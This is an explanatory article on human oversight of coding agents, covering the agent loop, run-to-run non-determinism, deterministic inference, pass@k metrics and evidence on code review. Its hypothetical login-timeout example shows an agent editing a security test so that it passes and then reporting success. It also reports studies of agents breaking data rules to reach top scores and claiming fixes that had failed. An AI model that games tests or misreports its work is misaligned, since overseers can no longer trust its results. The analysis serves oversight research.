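# Human oversight of coding agents: unpredictable tool use, fast output and proposed transparency mechanisms

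## How coding agents work and where people check them

A coding agent is a language model (a program trained to continue text) that works on software in a loop. It requests an action, such as reading a file, editing it or running a command, then receives the result and requests another, until it stops. Earlier programming assistants completed lines while a person typed, whereas an agent takes on a whole task, such as resolving a bug report, and returns a finished change. Well-known agents include Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, and Cursor. Coding agents spread quickly. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched 128,018 projects on GitHub, the most common site for hosting code, and estimated that 22% to 29% had adopted a coding agent by February 2026.

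Human oversight of a coding agent means that a person knows enough about its work to notice when something goes wrong, and can then stop or correct it. This is hard because the same request can lead to different actions each time, and because agents produce changes faster than people can read them.

### The loop

Willison (2025), in *Designing agentic loops*, defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model can't open a file or run a command by itself, since all it produces is text. An ordinary program around the model, the harness, turns some of that text into actions. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* and, for Codex, Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describe essentially the same cycle:

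1. The user writes a request. The harness sends it to the model along with standing instructions and a list of available tools.
2. The model replies. Its reply may contain a tool call, a piece of text in a fixed format that names a tool and its inputs, such as a search for the word "timeout" in all files.
3. The harness picks out the call and checks it against the user's settings. It then runs the call, refuses it, or shows a permission prompt, which asks the user to allow or refuse this one call.
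4. The harness adds the result to the text the model has received so far (the context) and queries the model again with all of it.
5. The cycle repeats until the model gives a reply with no tool call in it. The harness shows that reply to the user and hands back control.

A run, which many papers call a "trajectory", is everything from the request to this stop, in order. Runs vary a lot in length. Anthropic's worked example, for the request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", needs three rounds of tool calls and a closing message, while Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of calls before it returns control. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 real sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to have them logged. Those sessions contain about 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls, or roughly nine calls per prompt.

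According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the loop stops when the model judges that it has finished or needs more information. Nothing in the loop itself checks that the task is done. Users can cap the number of rounds or the cost, but Anthropic sets no cap by default. Refusing a tool call doesn't end the run. The model receives the refusal as the result of the call, then typically tries another way or reports that it could not proceed.

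The context also has a maximum size. When a long run approaches it, the harness replaces older messages with a summary, which may omit specific instructions from early in the conversation, such as "leave the tests alone". Anthropic advises putting lasting rules in a project file, which the harness sends with every request.

The harness carries out the model's tool calls, so it can also log them. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code saves each message, tool use and result to a file on the user's machine. A record is a stored account like this one, made by the harness or the operating system. The closing message is also an account, but the model writes it. In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents, who doubted the reliability of agent-written summaries and preferred to see observable actions.

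### One request, two runs

In a hypothetical case, users of an office application complain that it logs them out while they are still working. A developer asks an agent to "Fix the login timeout", then restores the original code and makes the same request again.

| | Settings run | Rewrite run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search | Looks for "timeout" in the code and finds a limit of 15 minutes in a settings file | Opens the session module, the code that tracks who is logged in |
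| Edit | Raises the limit to 60 minutes | Rewrites the module so that any signal from an open page keeps the login alive |
| First test run | All tests pass, since they read the limit from the settings file | One test fails: it simulates a user who walks away from an open page, and expects the login to end |
| Next step | None | Changes the test to expect a login that stays open, then runs the tests again; all pass |
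| Closing message | "Fixed the login timeout. All tests pass." | "Fixed the login timeout. All tests pass." |

Both closing messages are true. After the settings run, the developer can easily decide whether 60 minutes is acceptable. After the rewrite run, a page left open on a shared computer stays logged in until someone closes it, and the one test that guarded against this now requires it. The developer might accept that for an internal tool, but it is a security decision, and they can't make it without knowing about the change.

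The rewrite run reflects two traits that *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) lists as ordinary for coding agents: they infer what an underspecified request leaves out, and they may modify their own tests. The request in this case never specified what would count as a fix. Test results alone can't distinguish the two runs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same point about benchmarks, where different runs can get the same test-based score. Similarly, *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) found across 143,209 runs that agents with nearly equal success could work in reproducibly different ways.

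### Before the run

Developers can check a coding agent at three points, the first of which is before it starts. They can set permissions that let a tool run freely, require approval for each use, or forbid it (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026, *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*). They can also write instructions, usually in a file that stays with the project. Many agents can draft a plan first. In Claude Code's plan mode, for example, the agent explores the code and proposes an approach without editing the source files.

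Changing direction is easy at this point because the agent has not written anything yet. The developer sees the intended approach and the limits on what the agent can do, though some limits are stronger than others. The harness enforces a permission rule whatever text the model produces, at least for the tools it controls. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox, which restricts file and network access, covers only Codex's own command tool, so tools from outside services have to supply their own safeguards. An instruction, however, is only more text in the context, and the agent may not follow it. One of the 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) said that the agent sometimes follows instructions and "sometimes it tries to go on a tangent".

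The developer can't yet see what the agent will run into. "Find where the login expires, correct it, run the tests" is a reasonable plan, and both runs fit it. A more detailed plan would have distinguished editing a setting from rewriting a module, but it could hardly have mentioned the failing test, because the test only failed once the new module existed. A rule against editing test files would have caught the edit to that test, if somebody had thought of the rule and it also covered edits made through the command line.

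### During the run

While the agent works, the developer can read the live output, answer permission prompts and interrupt it. The number of prompts depends on the settings, and the defaults have changed. In September 2025 Willison described agents like Claude Code as asking for approval of almost every command by default, which he found tedious. Current versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in a mode where an automated classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks risky ones without asking the user. Users who want to approve each edit and command themselves now have to select a different mode.

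A permission prompt shows the user the exact action while they can still prevent it. For some actions, this is the last point at which checking is useful. Claude Code copies a file before editing it so that the user can restore the old version, but Anthropic warns that this doesn't work for databases, deployments and other remote systems.

Prompts are a weak check because each one covers a single step. In the rewrite run, one prompt would show new code for the session module, with no sign that a test is about to fail. A later prompt would show a small edit to a test, which looks harmless on its own. The developer has to connect the two to see the problem, possibly with several routine approvals in between. The live output makes the connection clear by showing the test fail and the agent then change it, but only to someone watching at that moment.

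Few people watch coding agents as they work. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely monitored agents in real time, perhaps because they mostly handed over small tasks. Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted 4.5% of runs, that agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification, and that about one run in a thousand took almost an hour or more. Live output can also be incomplete. In 48% of the Claude Code sessions in Baumann and colleagues' data, the agent passed at least one task to a subagent, a second agent with its own context. The subagent's tool calls don't appear in the main conversation, which receives a summary at the end.

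### After the run

People do most of their checking after the agent has stopped. In a team, the agent's work often arrives as a pull request, a set of proposed code changes submitted for review before being merged into the shared code. According to GitHub's *Pull requests*, a reviewer gets a description, the history of the changes, the results of automated tests and scans, and a line-by-line comparison of the old and new files, called the diff.

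The diff shows every change to the proposed files, which a plan or permission prompt cannot do. In the rewrite run, it contains both the new session module and the altered test, so a careful reader could work out what went wrong. How carefully someone reads it depends partly on how much else it contains. Someone who looks only at the test results would miss the problem, because all the tests pass. According to *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026), checks on behaviour and output do not necessarily show how a change fits into the surrounding code.

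The diff doesn't show the order of events. A reviewer can see that the agent changed a test, but not that the test had failed minutes earlier because of the new module. That sequence distinguishes updating an outdated test from silencing a useful one.

The diff also omits actions that don't change the files. In the sessions Baumann and colleagues studied, more than 45% of tool calls were shell commands, which are text instructions to the operating system. Most were file operations or routine version control, but a command that deletes database rows or sends a file to another computer would not appear in the diff. A reviewer could find it by opening a record of the session, if the harness kept one. According to Yan and colleagues, existing tools mainly present final outputs or one long chronological log, which makes checking the record less useful than it could be.

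### Two difficulties

Coding agents are non-deterministic, meaning that the same request, model and settings can produce different runs. This happens in part because the model chooses each piece of text partly at random. A developer can check once what an ordinary script does and then reuse it with some confidence, but even a coding agent run that the developer watched and approved is a weak guide to the next. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) ran each task ten times on the same code and reported "wildly different footprints" in how much text the agent processed and how many files it read. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a measurement by Bjarnason and colleagues in which runs diverged within the first few percent of their text.

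The other difficulty is that agents produce changes faster than people read them. Robbes and colleagues found that commits (saved sets of changes) made with an agent's help are larger than those made by people alone. In Baumann and colleagues' data, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code rose from under 20% to over 50% within eight months, though the data come from early adopters who volunteered their logs. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they had to review the code again after each fix, because the agent might have changed something elsewhere. *Hedwig* (2026), which presents a system for adjusting how much an agent may do alone, surveyed 21 experienced users. Their most common worry, named by 13, was subtle bugs that pass review, but 11 preferred to check in only at key milestones.

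Each difficulty would be manageable without the other. If runs repeated themselves, a person could study one closely and let the rest through. If changes came slowly, someone could read all of them and it would matter much less how the agent got there. Opinions on what to do about the combination fall into four views, and a team can hold more than one of them:

- People should read the code, because nobody can answer for a change that no person has understood.
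- People should check plans, limits and tests, and leave the individual lines to the agent.
- Automated reviewers, models that judge tool calls or code changes in place of a person or before one, should make most of the decisions, because they can work at the agents' speed.
- The harness should record every run, so that anyone can later trace a piece of code back to the request, tool calls and test results that produced it.

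## Why the same request leads to different tool calls

Some of the variation between runs is deliberate, because the model generates text partly at random. The rest comes from rounding on the servers that run the model, updates that providers make without notice, and changes in the files and networks the agent works with. Users can often turn off the deliberate randomness, but the agent still won't reliably make the same tool calls.

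### Random choice of words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software that runs the model draws one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. A tool call is also a string of tokens, so chance can decide which file the agent opens or which command it runs. If a model assigns a 70% probability to searching for a word and 30% to opening a particular file, two runs will differ at that point 42% of the time.

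The temperature setting controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. A higher temperature raises the odds of unlikely tokens, and at zero the software always picks the most likely one. Even at zero, the same text often produces different replies, because the model's calculation comes out slightly differently from one request to the next, although its numbers are fixed.

### Rounding and shared servers

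Computers store most fractions only approximately and round the result after each addition. In a common number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. The order of the additions affects the last digits, and sometimes much more. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from September 2025, gives an example of eight numbers that should add up to zero but produced 102 different totals when added in shuffled orders.

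A model adds thousands of numbers to score a single token. A difference in the last digits of a score usually has no effect because one token is well ahead of the others. But when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one scores highest, so the model picks a different word even at temperature zero.

The order of the additions changes mostly with the number of other people using the server. To keep the hardware busy, a server processes requests from many users together in a batch. Depending on the batch size, it splits the additions across the processor differently or switches to a different routine for the same calculation.

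Thinking Machines Lab argues that the same request can produce different outputs because the server processes it together with a changing set of other requests. The lab disputes the more common explanation, that graphics processors work on many parts of a sum at once and finish them in an unpredictable order. Repeating the same large multiplication a thousand times on a graphics processor gave results identical to the last bit. But the result for one row of data changed when the processor handled that row alone instead of together with 2,047 others. A server that received exactly the same set of requests would therefore produce the same outputs, but each user controls only one request in the set, and the load from other users changes from moment to moment.

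The post also measured how much this matters. Qwen3-235B, a large open model, received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were the same for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and the replies diverged from there.

Differences like this can also change the final answer. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Detent* that changing only the load on a server changed a model's answers to 33 of 1,319 school-level maths problems (2.5%). That rate is easy to ignore for a single question, but an agent queries the model again after every tool call, so these differences have more chances to occur.

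### Updates and surroundings

Strictly speaking, an agent becomes a different agent when its model changes, but its users can't always tell when this happens. The experiments in *Identical Runs, Different Results* used fixed agent versions and model names, but the hosting services still controlled which build of each model ran, and nobody recorded the builds used.

*Agentic Security* (Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues, 2026) reports that, while the team was building a system for authorised security testing, the component that composed test attacks suddenly refused work it had done a week earlier. The team's code had not changed, but the provider had changed the safety classifier that screens requests.

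Harness updates can have similar effects, since the harness supplies the standing instructions that come before every request. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 under two sets of instructions that differed only in the name they gave the agent. On ten coding problems, the estimated chance of at least one success in five attempts was 99% under one name and 79% under the other. Different results on as few as two problems could produce a gap this large, so it only hints that such details matter.

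The agent's surroundings can also change between runs. A colleague may merge new code, a package server may offer a newer version of a library, or a website may be down. Differences in timing alone can also change what the agent does next. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) submitted programs to LeetCode, a website that rejects programs that take too long, and noted that identical code can pass on one submission and run out of time on another. An agent that receives such a failure may start to repair code that works.

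How much an agent's environment contributes to the variation between runs depends on the task. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, agents improved a program that predicts late flights, working in sealed environments with no network access except to the model. Re-running a finished program changed its score by about 0.0002, whereas the scores of two runs by the same agent and model differed by 0.0147 on average. This suggests that almost all the variation came from the model and its servers. For an agent that depends on live websites or a shared test machine, more of the variation would probably come from the environment.

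### How a small difference spreads

The model computes each token from the text before it, including the tokens it has already generated. If two runs differ in one word, the probabilities of all later tokens therefore shift a little. Once the runs make different tool calls, they also get different results back and work from different information about the project, and nothing in the loop makes them converge again.

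*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) traces two runs of the same agent at temperature zero. The task was to add a method to a class in Django, a framework for building websites. Both runs produced the same reasoning for 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code".

In the first run, the agent searched only the file it assumed was the right one. It was the right file, but the agent inserted the new method in the wrong place and broke the code. In the second run, the agent searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

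Runs usually diverge much earlier than that. For one of the models, DeepSWE-preview, half of the compared pairs had diverged by the fifth token at its recommended temperature. At temperature zero, half had diverged by token 56, which is still near the start of a run of thousands of tokens.

Long runs almost never repeat exactly, because two runs match only if they agree on every decision. If the chance of agreeing on each decision, given agreement on all the earlier ones, is at most q, then the chance of matching on all L decisions is at most q^L. Noumi and colleagues use this bound to explain why two customers got different numbers of findings when they repeated a security scan on unchanged code.

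If q is 98%, two runs of 40 decisions match at most 45% of the time, and two runs of 200 decisions at most 2%. The 98% is assumed for illustration, but it isn't pessimistic. If an agent makes its usual choice 99 times out of 100, two runs both make that choice 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%, of the time.

With 200 decisions that each have a 2% chance of disagreement, halving either number raises the bound to about 13%. The formula therefore doesn't quite support Noumi and colleagues' conclusion that reducing the number of sampled decisions helps far more than making each one more predictable.

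Their practical advice is sound for a different reason. A harness can use fixed rules for some decisions instead of leaving them to the model, such as how to sort files into types, and those decisions then come out the same every time. Lowering the temperature does not make the model's decisions fully repeatable, because the rounding differences remain.

### What repeated runs show

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much all this affects success on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks taken from real GitHub issues and graded by automated tests. They combined three models with two harnesses and two temperatures, then ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on the whole set, for a total of 60,000 task runs. They kept everything they could control the same across the ten repeats of each combination.

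The best and worst of ten identical evaluations differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. An improvement of two or three points in a published score may therefore be luck if each agent was evaluated only once. The table gives the average share of tasks solved, with the standard deviation across the ten evaluations.

| Model and harness | Recommended temperature | Temperature zero |
| --- | --- | --- |
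| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |

Setting the temperature to zero didn't reduce the spread for any of the six pairs, and it made DeepSWE-preview solve over a third fewer tasks.

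These percentages understate the variation a developer sees when running an agent once to fix one bug. Across 500 tasks, lucky and unlucky runs mostly cancel out, so the total can be fairly steady even when individual tasks succeed in one run and fail in another.

*Identical Runs, Different Results*, a September 2026 study, paired three agents with two models and ran each pairing 52 times on the flight-delay task. It scored each finished program by how often the program ranked a late flight above a punctual one, with 1.0 as a perfect score. The average scores of the best and worst pairings were 0.0095 apart, while the typical standard deviation within a single pairing was 0.0107. The choice of agent and model therefore affected the score less than the variation between runs did. Someone who compared two agents on the same model by averaging three runs of each would have preferred the weaker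 one 28% to 44% of the time.

The runs also varied in whether they followed the instructions, which told agents to train only on the training data and not to compute features from the flights they were predicting. Ten of the 312 runs broke one of these rules, including the seven with the highest scores in the study.

All the models in these two studies are open-weight, so anyone can download them. Neither study shows how much the leading closed models vary, and those may well be more consistent on the same tasks, simply because they fail less often. *Identical Runs, Different Results* cites the HarnessTax study, in which the strongest pairing solved 97.8% of its attempts on 30 tasks from a related benchmark. At that success rate, outcomes can't vary much. Even if the failures were spread evenly over the tasks, five attempts in a row would all succeed about 89% of the time. But people also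 give stronger agents harder work, where they succeed less often and their results vary more.

### Solving a task once and solving it every time

An average success rate hides whether an agent solves the same tasks every time or different ones each time. Two other measures bring this out. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs solves a task, and pass^k is the chance that all k runs do. With k = 1 both are the ordinary success rate. To estimate them, researchers run the agent n times on a task, count the c successes, and work out how often a random selection of k runs would contain at least one success or nothing but successes:

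- pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a set of a items, and it is zero when b is larger than a. For a whole benchmark, researchers average the results over all tasks.

Take a task that an agent solves in 8 of 10 runs. There are only two failures, so any selection of five runs contains a success, and pass@5 is 100%. Of the 252 ways to choose five runs out of ten, 56 contain only successes, so pass^5 is 22%. (Multiplying 0.8 by itself five times gives 33%. That would be right if 80% were known to be the agent's true success rate, but with only ten runs to go on, this shortcut comes out too high on average.)

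DeepSWE-preview, run on the R2E-Gym harness at its recommended temperature, had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. The pass@5 is more than three times the pass^5, so the agent could look much better or worse depending on which number is quoted. Subtracting pass^5 from pass@5 shows that five runs would include both successes and failures for 37% of tasks. That share was 27% for Devstral-2 on nano-agent, the strongest pair Bjarnason and colleagues examined at recommended temperatures.

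The right measure depends on how a team works. Pass@k suits people who can run an agent several times and recognise a good result. Jiang and colleagues argue that most engineers run an agent once and need it to work, so pass@1 is closer to what they experience. Pass^k suits teams whose agent repeatedly does the same kind of job without close supervision.

Jiang and colleagues also warn against misusing the formula by setting n to the number of tests in a single run instead of the number of runs. This is a mistake because tests of one program aren't independent attempts at writing it. A program that passes 4 of its 10 tests would get a pass@5 of 98%, although the agent ran only once and failed.

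### Making the model repeatable

Engineers can remove the effect of other users' requests by making inference (running a trained model to get its output) batch-invariant, which means that a request gets the same output whatever else is in the batch. The definition in *CoRun* (2026) also requires that the output not depend on the request's position in the batch.

Thinking Machines Lab kept the order of additions the same for every batch size in the three kinds of operation that sum many numbers. With this change, all 1,000 replies to the Feynman question were identical.

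Adding numbers in a fixed order is slower. A server normally divides each long sum among many processor cores when a batch is small, so that none stand idle, and divides it differently when a batch is large. A fixed order limits this flexibility. In the original test, generating 1,000 replies with a small model took 42 seconds with a fixed order, up from 26.

The developers of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving models, later added deterministic modes of their own. Xin and colleagues found that these modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings. The slowdown can also affect people who didn't ask for repeatability. According to *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needs it forces the whole batch onto the slower routines, which cut the server's output by 56% in one test. *LLM-42* suggests that this may be why deterministic inference remained mostly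 a tool for debugging and verification.

Methods with less slowdown have appeared since. Many of the fast routines are batch-invariant by themselves, and the variation comes from switching between them as the batch changes. Xin and colleagues kept the fast routines but fixed the values that determine which one the server uses. Their method took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as the standard settings. *BlockLock* (2026) instead keeps the shape of the batch constant and reports a slowdown of 5.4% to 6.9%, though with small models and only four requests at a time. If large commercial services can get similar results, speed will no longer be a strong reason to avoid deterministic inference.

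Even then, it would make only one part of the system repeatable. Xin and colleagues list what has to stay the same for their guarantee to hold:

- the text the model receives
- the seed, a number that determines the outcome of the random draws
- the model and its code
- the hardware, the serving software and its settings

Users of a hosted model control the text and perhaps the seed. The provider controls the rest.

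Even keeping the text the same is hard for an agent, because the text includes every tool result. For example, test programs often print how long the tests took. If one run gets "3.1 seconds" and another gets "3.2 seconds", the model receives two different inputs, and even a fully deterministic model may continue differently. Replay avoids this difference by feeding back stored results, but a new run on a live project can't reuse them.

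Deterministic inference is therefore more useful for investigating a run than for predicting one. A developer who wants to know whether an instruction caused a bad edit can change the instruction, keep everything else fixed and compare the results. Without deterministic inference, any difference might be due to chance.

### Whether variation defeats testing

A test result for an ordinary program stays valid until somebody changes the program. This isn't true of coding agents, so some people conclude that testing can't give assurance about them.

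Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, takes the opposite view and recommends managing agents like human developers, who are also fallible. Companies get consistent results from developers without reviewing everything they do. Managers set objectives and boundaries, arrange for people to check each other's work, and step in when something goes wrong. A developer overseeing agents might use a dashboard that raises an alarm only when a measure of success falls below 98%, and look at the code occasionally.

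The two sides are partly talking about different things. A team can test the code an agent writes as it would test a person's code, and the agent's variability doesn't make those tests any weaker. Testing the agent itself means predicting future runs, and past runs allow only a statistical prediction, much as a factory judges its products by inspecting a sample.

A statistical prediction is good enough for common failures. If an agent fails on a third of tasks, a few dozen runs will make that obvious. Small differences take more runs to detect. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point improvement on their benchmark takes about 9 full evaluations of each agent, and a one-point improvement about 36.

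Rare failures are the main problem because a short trial can easily miss them. About 3% of the runs in *Identical Runs, Different Results* broke a data rule. A team that ran an agent with that failure rate ten times would have a 72% chance of seeing no violation, and might then reasonably conclude that the agent follows the rules. A team would need about 3,000 runs without a violation to show with 95% confidence that an agent breaks a rule in fewer than one run in a thousand. All of those runs would have to use the same model, harness and kind of task, so an update halfway through would undermine the result.

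This also limits the comparison with human developers. A company's developers have different habits, so they make at least partly different mistakes, and they don't all change their habits at once. But thousands of teams use the same few models, and an update can change the behaviour of all their agents on the same day.

A dashboard doesn't fully make up for this, because it only helps if it measures the right thing. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, most of the rule-breaking runs would have shown up as excellent results. Thoughtworks partly accepts this limitation and wants engineers to look at the code occasionally, because agents can produce work that looks right and passes its tests but still has problems that no monitor flags.

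Still, Thoughtworks is right that a process can be reliable even when its individual steps aren't. Variation can even help. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, taking the best of three attempts raised the typical score from 0.7412 to 0.7493, close to the gain from switching to a larger and much more expensive model. This worked because the researchers rejected the rule-breaking attempts before comparing scores. A team that can't recognise a bad run doesn't get this benefit from extra runs.

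### Different routes, different outcomes

Much of the variation between runs is harmless. Two runs may read the same files in a different order, or phrase a search differently, and still produce equivalent code.

Noumi and colleagues accept that the tool calls will vary and try to make the results consistent. They recommend removing duplicate findings from a security scan, sorting the rest in a fixed way and looking up the severity of each in a table, although their system still uses the model as a fallback for severity. To compare two scans, they divide the number of findings the scans share by the number that appear in either. If two scans share eight findings and each has one that the other lacks, the overlap is 80%, even if hardly any of their tool calls match.

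A team that does this has to decide what counts as the outcome. The two login-timeout runs had the same outcome if the team considers only whether the tests pass, but different outcomes if it also considers who stays logged in. The steps a run takes can also matter, even when the resulting code is the same. For instance, one run might send a customer file to an outside server.

Even a stable outcome is weak evidence that the agent is right. Zhou and colleagues gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems, with two versions of the instructions and five attempts for each. On average, a model passed all five attempts or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems. These were single replies at a low temperature, without tools, so agents on longer tasks will probably be less consistent. But agents also repeat many of their failures. DeepSWE-preview's pass@5 was 52.9%, so all five attempts would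 typically fail on 47% of the tasks.

Running an agent several times and checking whether the results agree is therefore a weak test of correctness, because the model may make the same mistake each time. Disagreement does show that at least one run is worth a closer look. If a request leaves something out and the model tends to fill the gap wrongly, a more consistent model will make that mistake more often. With deterministic inference, a fixed seed and identical tool results, the rewrite run in the login-timeout example would repeat exactly, including the altered test.

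## The case for people reading the code

A developer who reads the whole diff of the rewrite run will see the altered test, even if nobody thought to forbid that edit. The strongest version of the view that people should read agents' code is that no change should ship until someone accountable for it understands what it does and why. If an agent produces more than its users can understand, they should slow it down or have it make smaller changes.

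Supporting human review of code doesn't require opposing coding agents. ordep.dev's *Writing Code Was Never The Bottleneck*, an essay on language models in software teams, argues that review, testing, debugging and coordination slowed teams more than writing code did. Agents produce code faster, which leaves people with more of it to understand.

### What tests leave out

Tests check only what someone thought to test. Suppose an agent speeds up a page that lists a customer's invoices but drops the condition that limits the list to that customer. If the test database contains only one customer, every test still passes. Someone reading the diff would see the deleted condition and probably realise that customers can now see each other's invoices.

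People also write incomplete tests for their own code, but an agent makes the gaps harder to predict. It fills in whatever the request leaves out, and a developer can't write a test for a decision they don't know the agent will make. If the agent also writes the tests, they may repeat any misunderstanding in the code.

Reading has a weakness too, because a diff doesn't show what the agent left out. If the agent had written the invoice page from scratch and never included the condition, there would be no deleted line to notice. A reader who knows how the project's other pages work would be much more likely to spot the omission, but might still miss it.

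### Knowledge of the code

Reviewing a change teaches the reviewer how that part of the software works, so more than one person can repair or extend it later. Before agents, the author already knew the code from writing it, but when an agent writes it, the reviewer may be the first person to understand it.

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested how much understanding people lose when an agent writes the code. They randomly assigned 54 computer science students to build a small browser game, a variant of tic-tac-toe, with one of two AI tools. One group used an agent that edited their files and let them accept or reject each edit. The other used a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so these students had to write or adapt the code themselves. The researchers didn't tell the students that they would later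 be asked questions about their code.

The agent users finished sooner and met more of the requirements. But they then scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower than the chatbot users on 12 questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained and what a particular edit would change. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, the average chatbot user did better than nearly four in five agent users.

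Next, all the students had 20 minutes to add features to their game, such as a reset button, with only the chatbot to help. Despite their weaker understanding, the agent users did slightly better, but they also started from more complete code. Once Balepur and colleagues adjusted for how accurate each student's first version was, the agent users did worse.

That adjusted comparison is less reliable than the main one, because a student who wrote the code largely by hand and still matched the agent's accuracy was probably already a strong programmer. The adjustment also accounted for scores on an earlier 12-question programming quiz, but a quiz that short can't capture every difference in skill.

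In the same study, agent users who accepted edits one file at a time answered 78% of the comprehension questions correctly, compared with 62% for those who accepted edits by sending their next prompt. These averages cover only seven and six students respectively, and the more careful reviewers had also scored higher on the quiz. Even so, the careful reviewers didn't reach the chatbot group's average. For these students, reading code was a poor substitute for writing it, so a rule that someone must read every change would probably preserve only part of the knowledge that a team used to gain by writing the code.

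Students whose main program file was shorter tended to understand it better, which gives some support for keeping changes small. Perhaps few people would do this unprompted, though. The agent users recognised that they understood less but still preferred the agent. One rarely reviewed the agent's edits despite expecting this to be "detrimental in the long run".

### Accountability

Someone who is responsible for a change should be able to explain it and to repair it if it fails. LLVM, an open-source project that makes tools for building compilers (programs that translate source code into instructions for a processor), applies this principle to everyone who submits code. Contributors may use any AI tool, but they remain the authors and must read everything they submit before asking anyone else to read it. They should also be able to answer questions about it during review.

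Managers answer for work they haven't examined in detail, so accountability doesn't always require understanding. But they can usually ask the employee who did the work and remembers the reasons for it. If a developer asks a model in a new session why it changed a test, the answer may be plausible but unrelated to the original edit, because the model has only the code and any saved record to go on.

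The law demands something like this in certain cases. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
- interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of the human tendency to rely on it too much
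- disregard or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it

High-risk systems are mainly those for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and safety components of regulated products such as lifts. A general-purpose coding agent that a team uses for ordinary software falls into neither group. If the team uses it to build a hiring system, Article 14 applies to the hiring system. Other articles regulate how the provider develops such a system, but Article 14 doesn't require anyone to read the system's source code.

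The duties were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for regulated products. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Article 14 supports the general idea that an overseer needs understanding, but it doesn't settle whether the overseer has to get it by reading code.

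### Agents seldom say when they are unsure

A human programmer who is unsure what a request means can ask. In the SWE-chat data, Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of runs, while users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46%. The 46% figure is rough because a language model classified the replies, and its labels matched human judges' only 79% of the time on whether a reply was an objection, but it is still far higher than 3%.

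Agents often carry on when the user wanted something else. In one session, an agent reported a successful fix, and the user replied with a screenshot of the feature still broken. The agent may have been mistakenly confident rather than unsure and silent. Either way, when an agent doesn't ask a question, the user still can't tell much about whether its change is sound, so someone has to look at the work.

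### Security warnings in real projects

SWE-chat also offers a rough comparison of agent-written and human-written code. Entire.io, the tool that logged the developers' sessions, links each session to the resulting commits and records which lines the agent wrote and which a person wrote. Baumann and colleagues first released the dataset in April 2026. The figures here come from a larger September version, which includes sessions from more than 700 projects.

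They ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for patterns associated with security problems, on the project before and after each commit. They then counted the warnings that had appeared or disappeared in the files the commit modified.

| Who wrote the committed code | Share of sessions | Warnings added per 1,000 lines | Warnings removed per 1,000 lines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People only | 25.0% | 0.12 | 0.04 |
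| People and the agent | 33.9% | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| The agent, at least 99% of lines | 41.1% | 0.47 | 0.08 |

Commits written almost entirely by agents added roughly one warning per 2,100 lines, compared with one per 8,300 for human-only commits, or about 3.8 times the rate. When people and agents wrote the code together, the rate was close to that of human-only commits.

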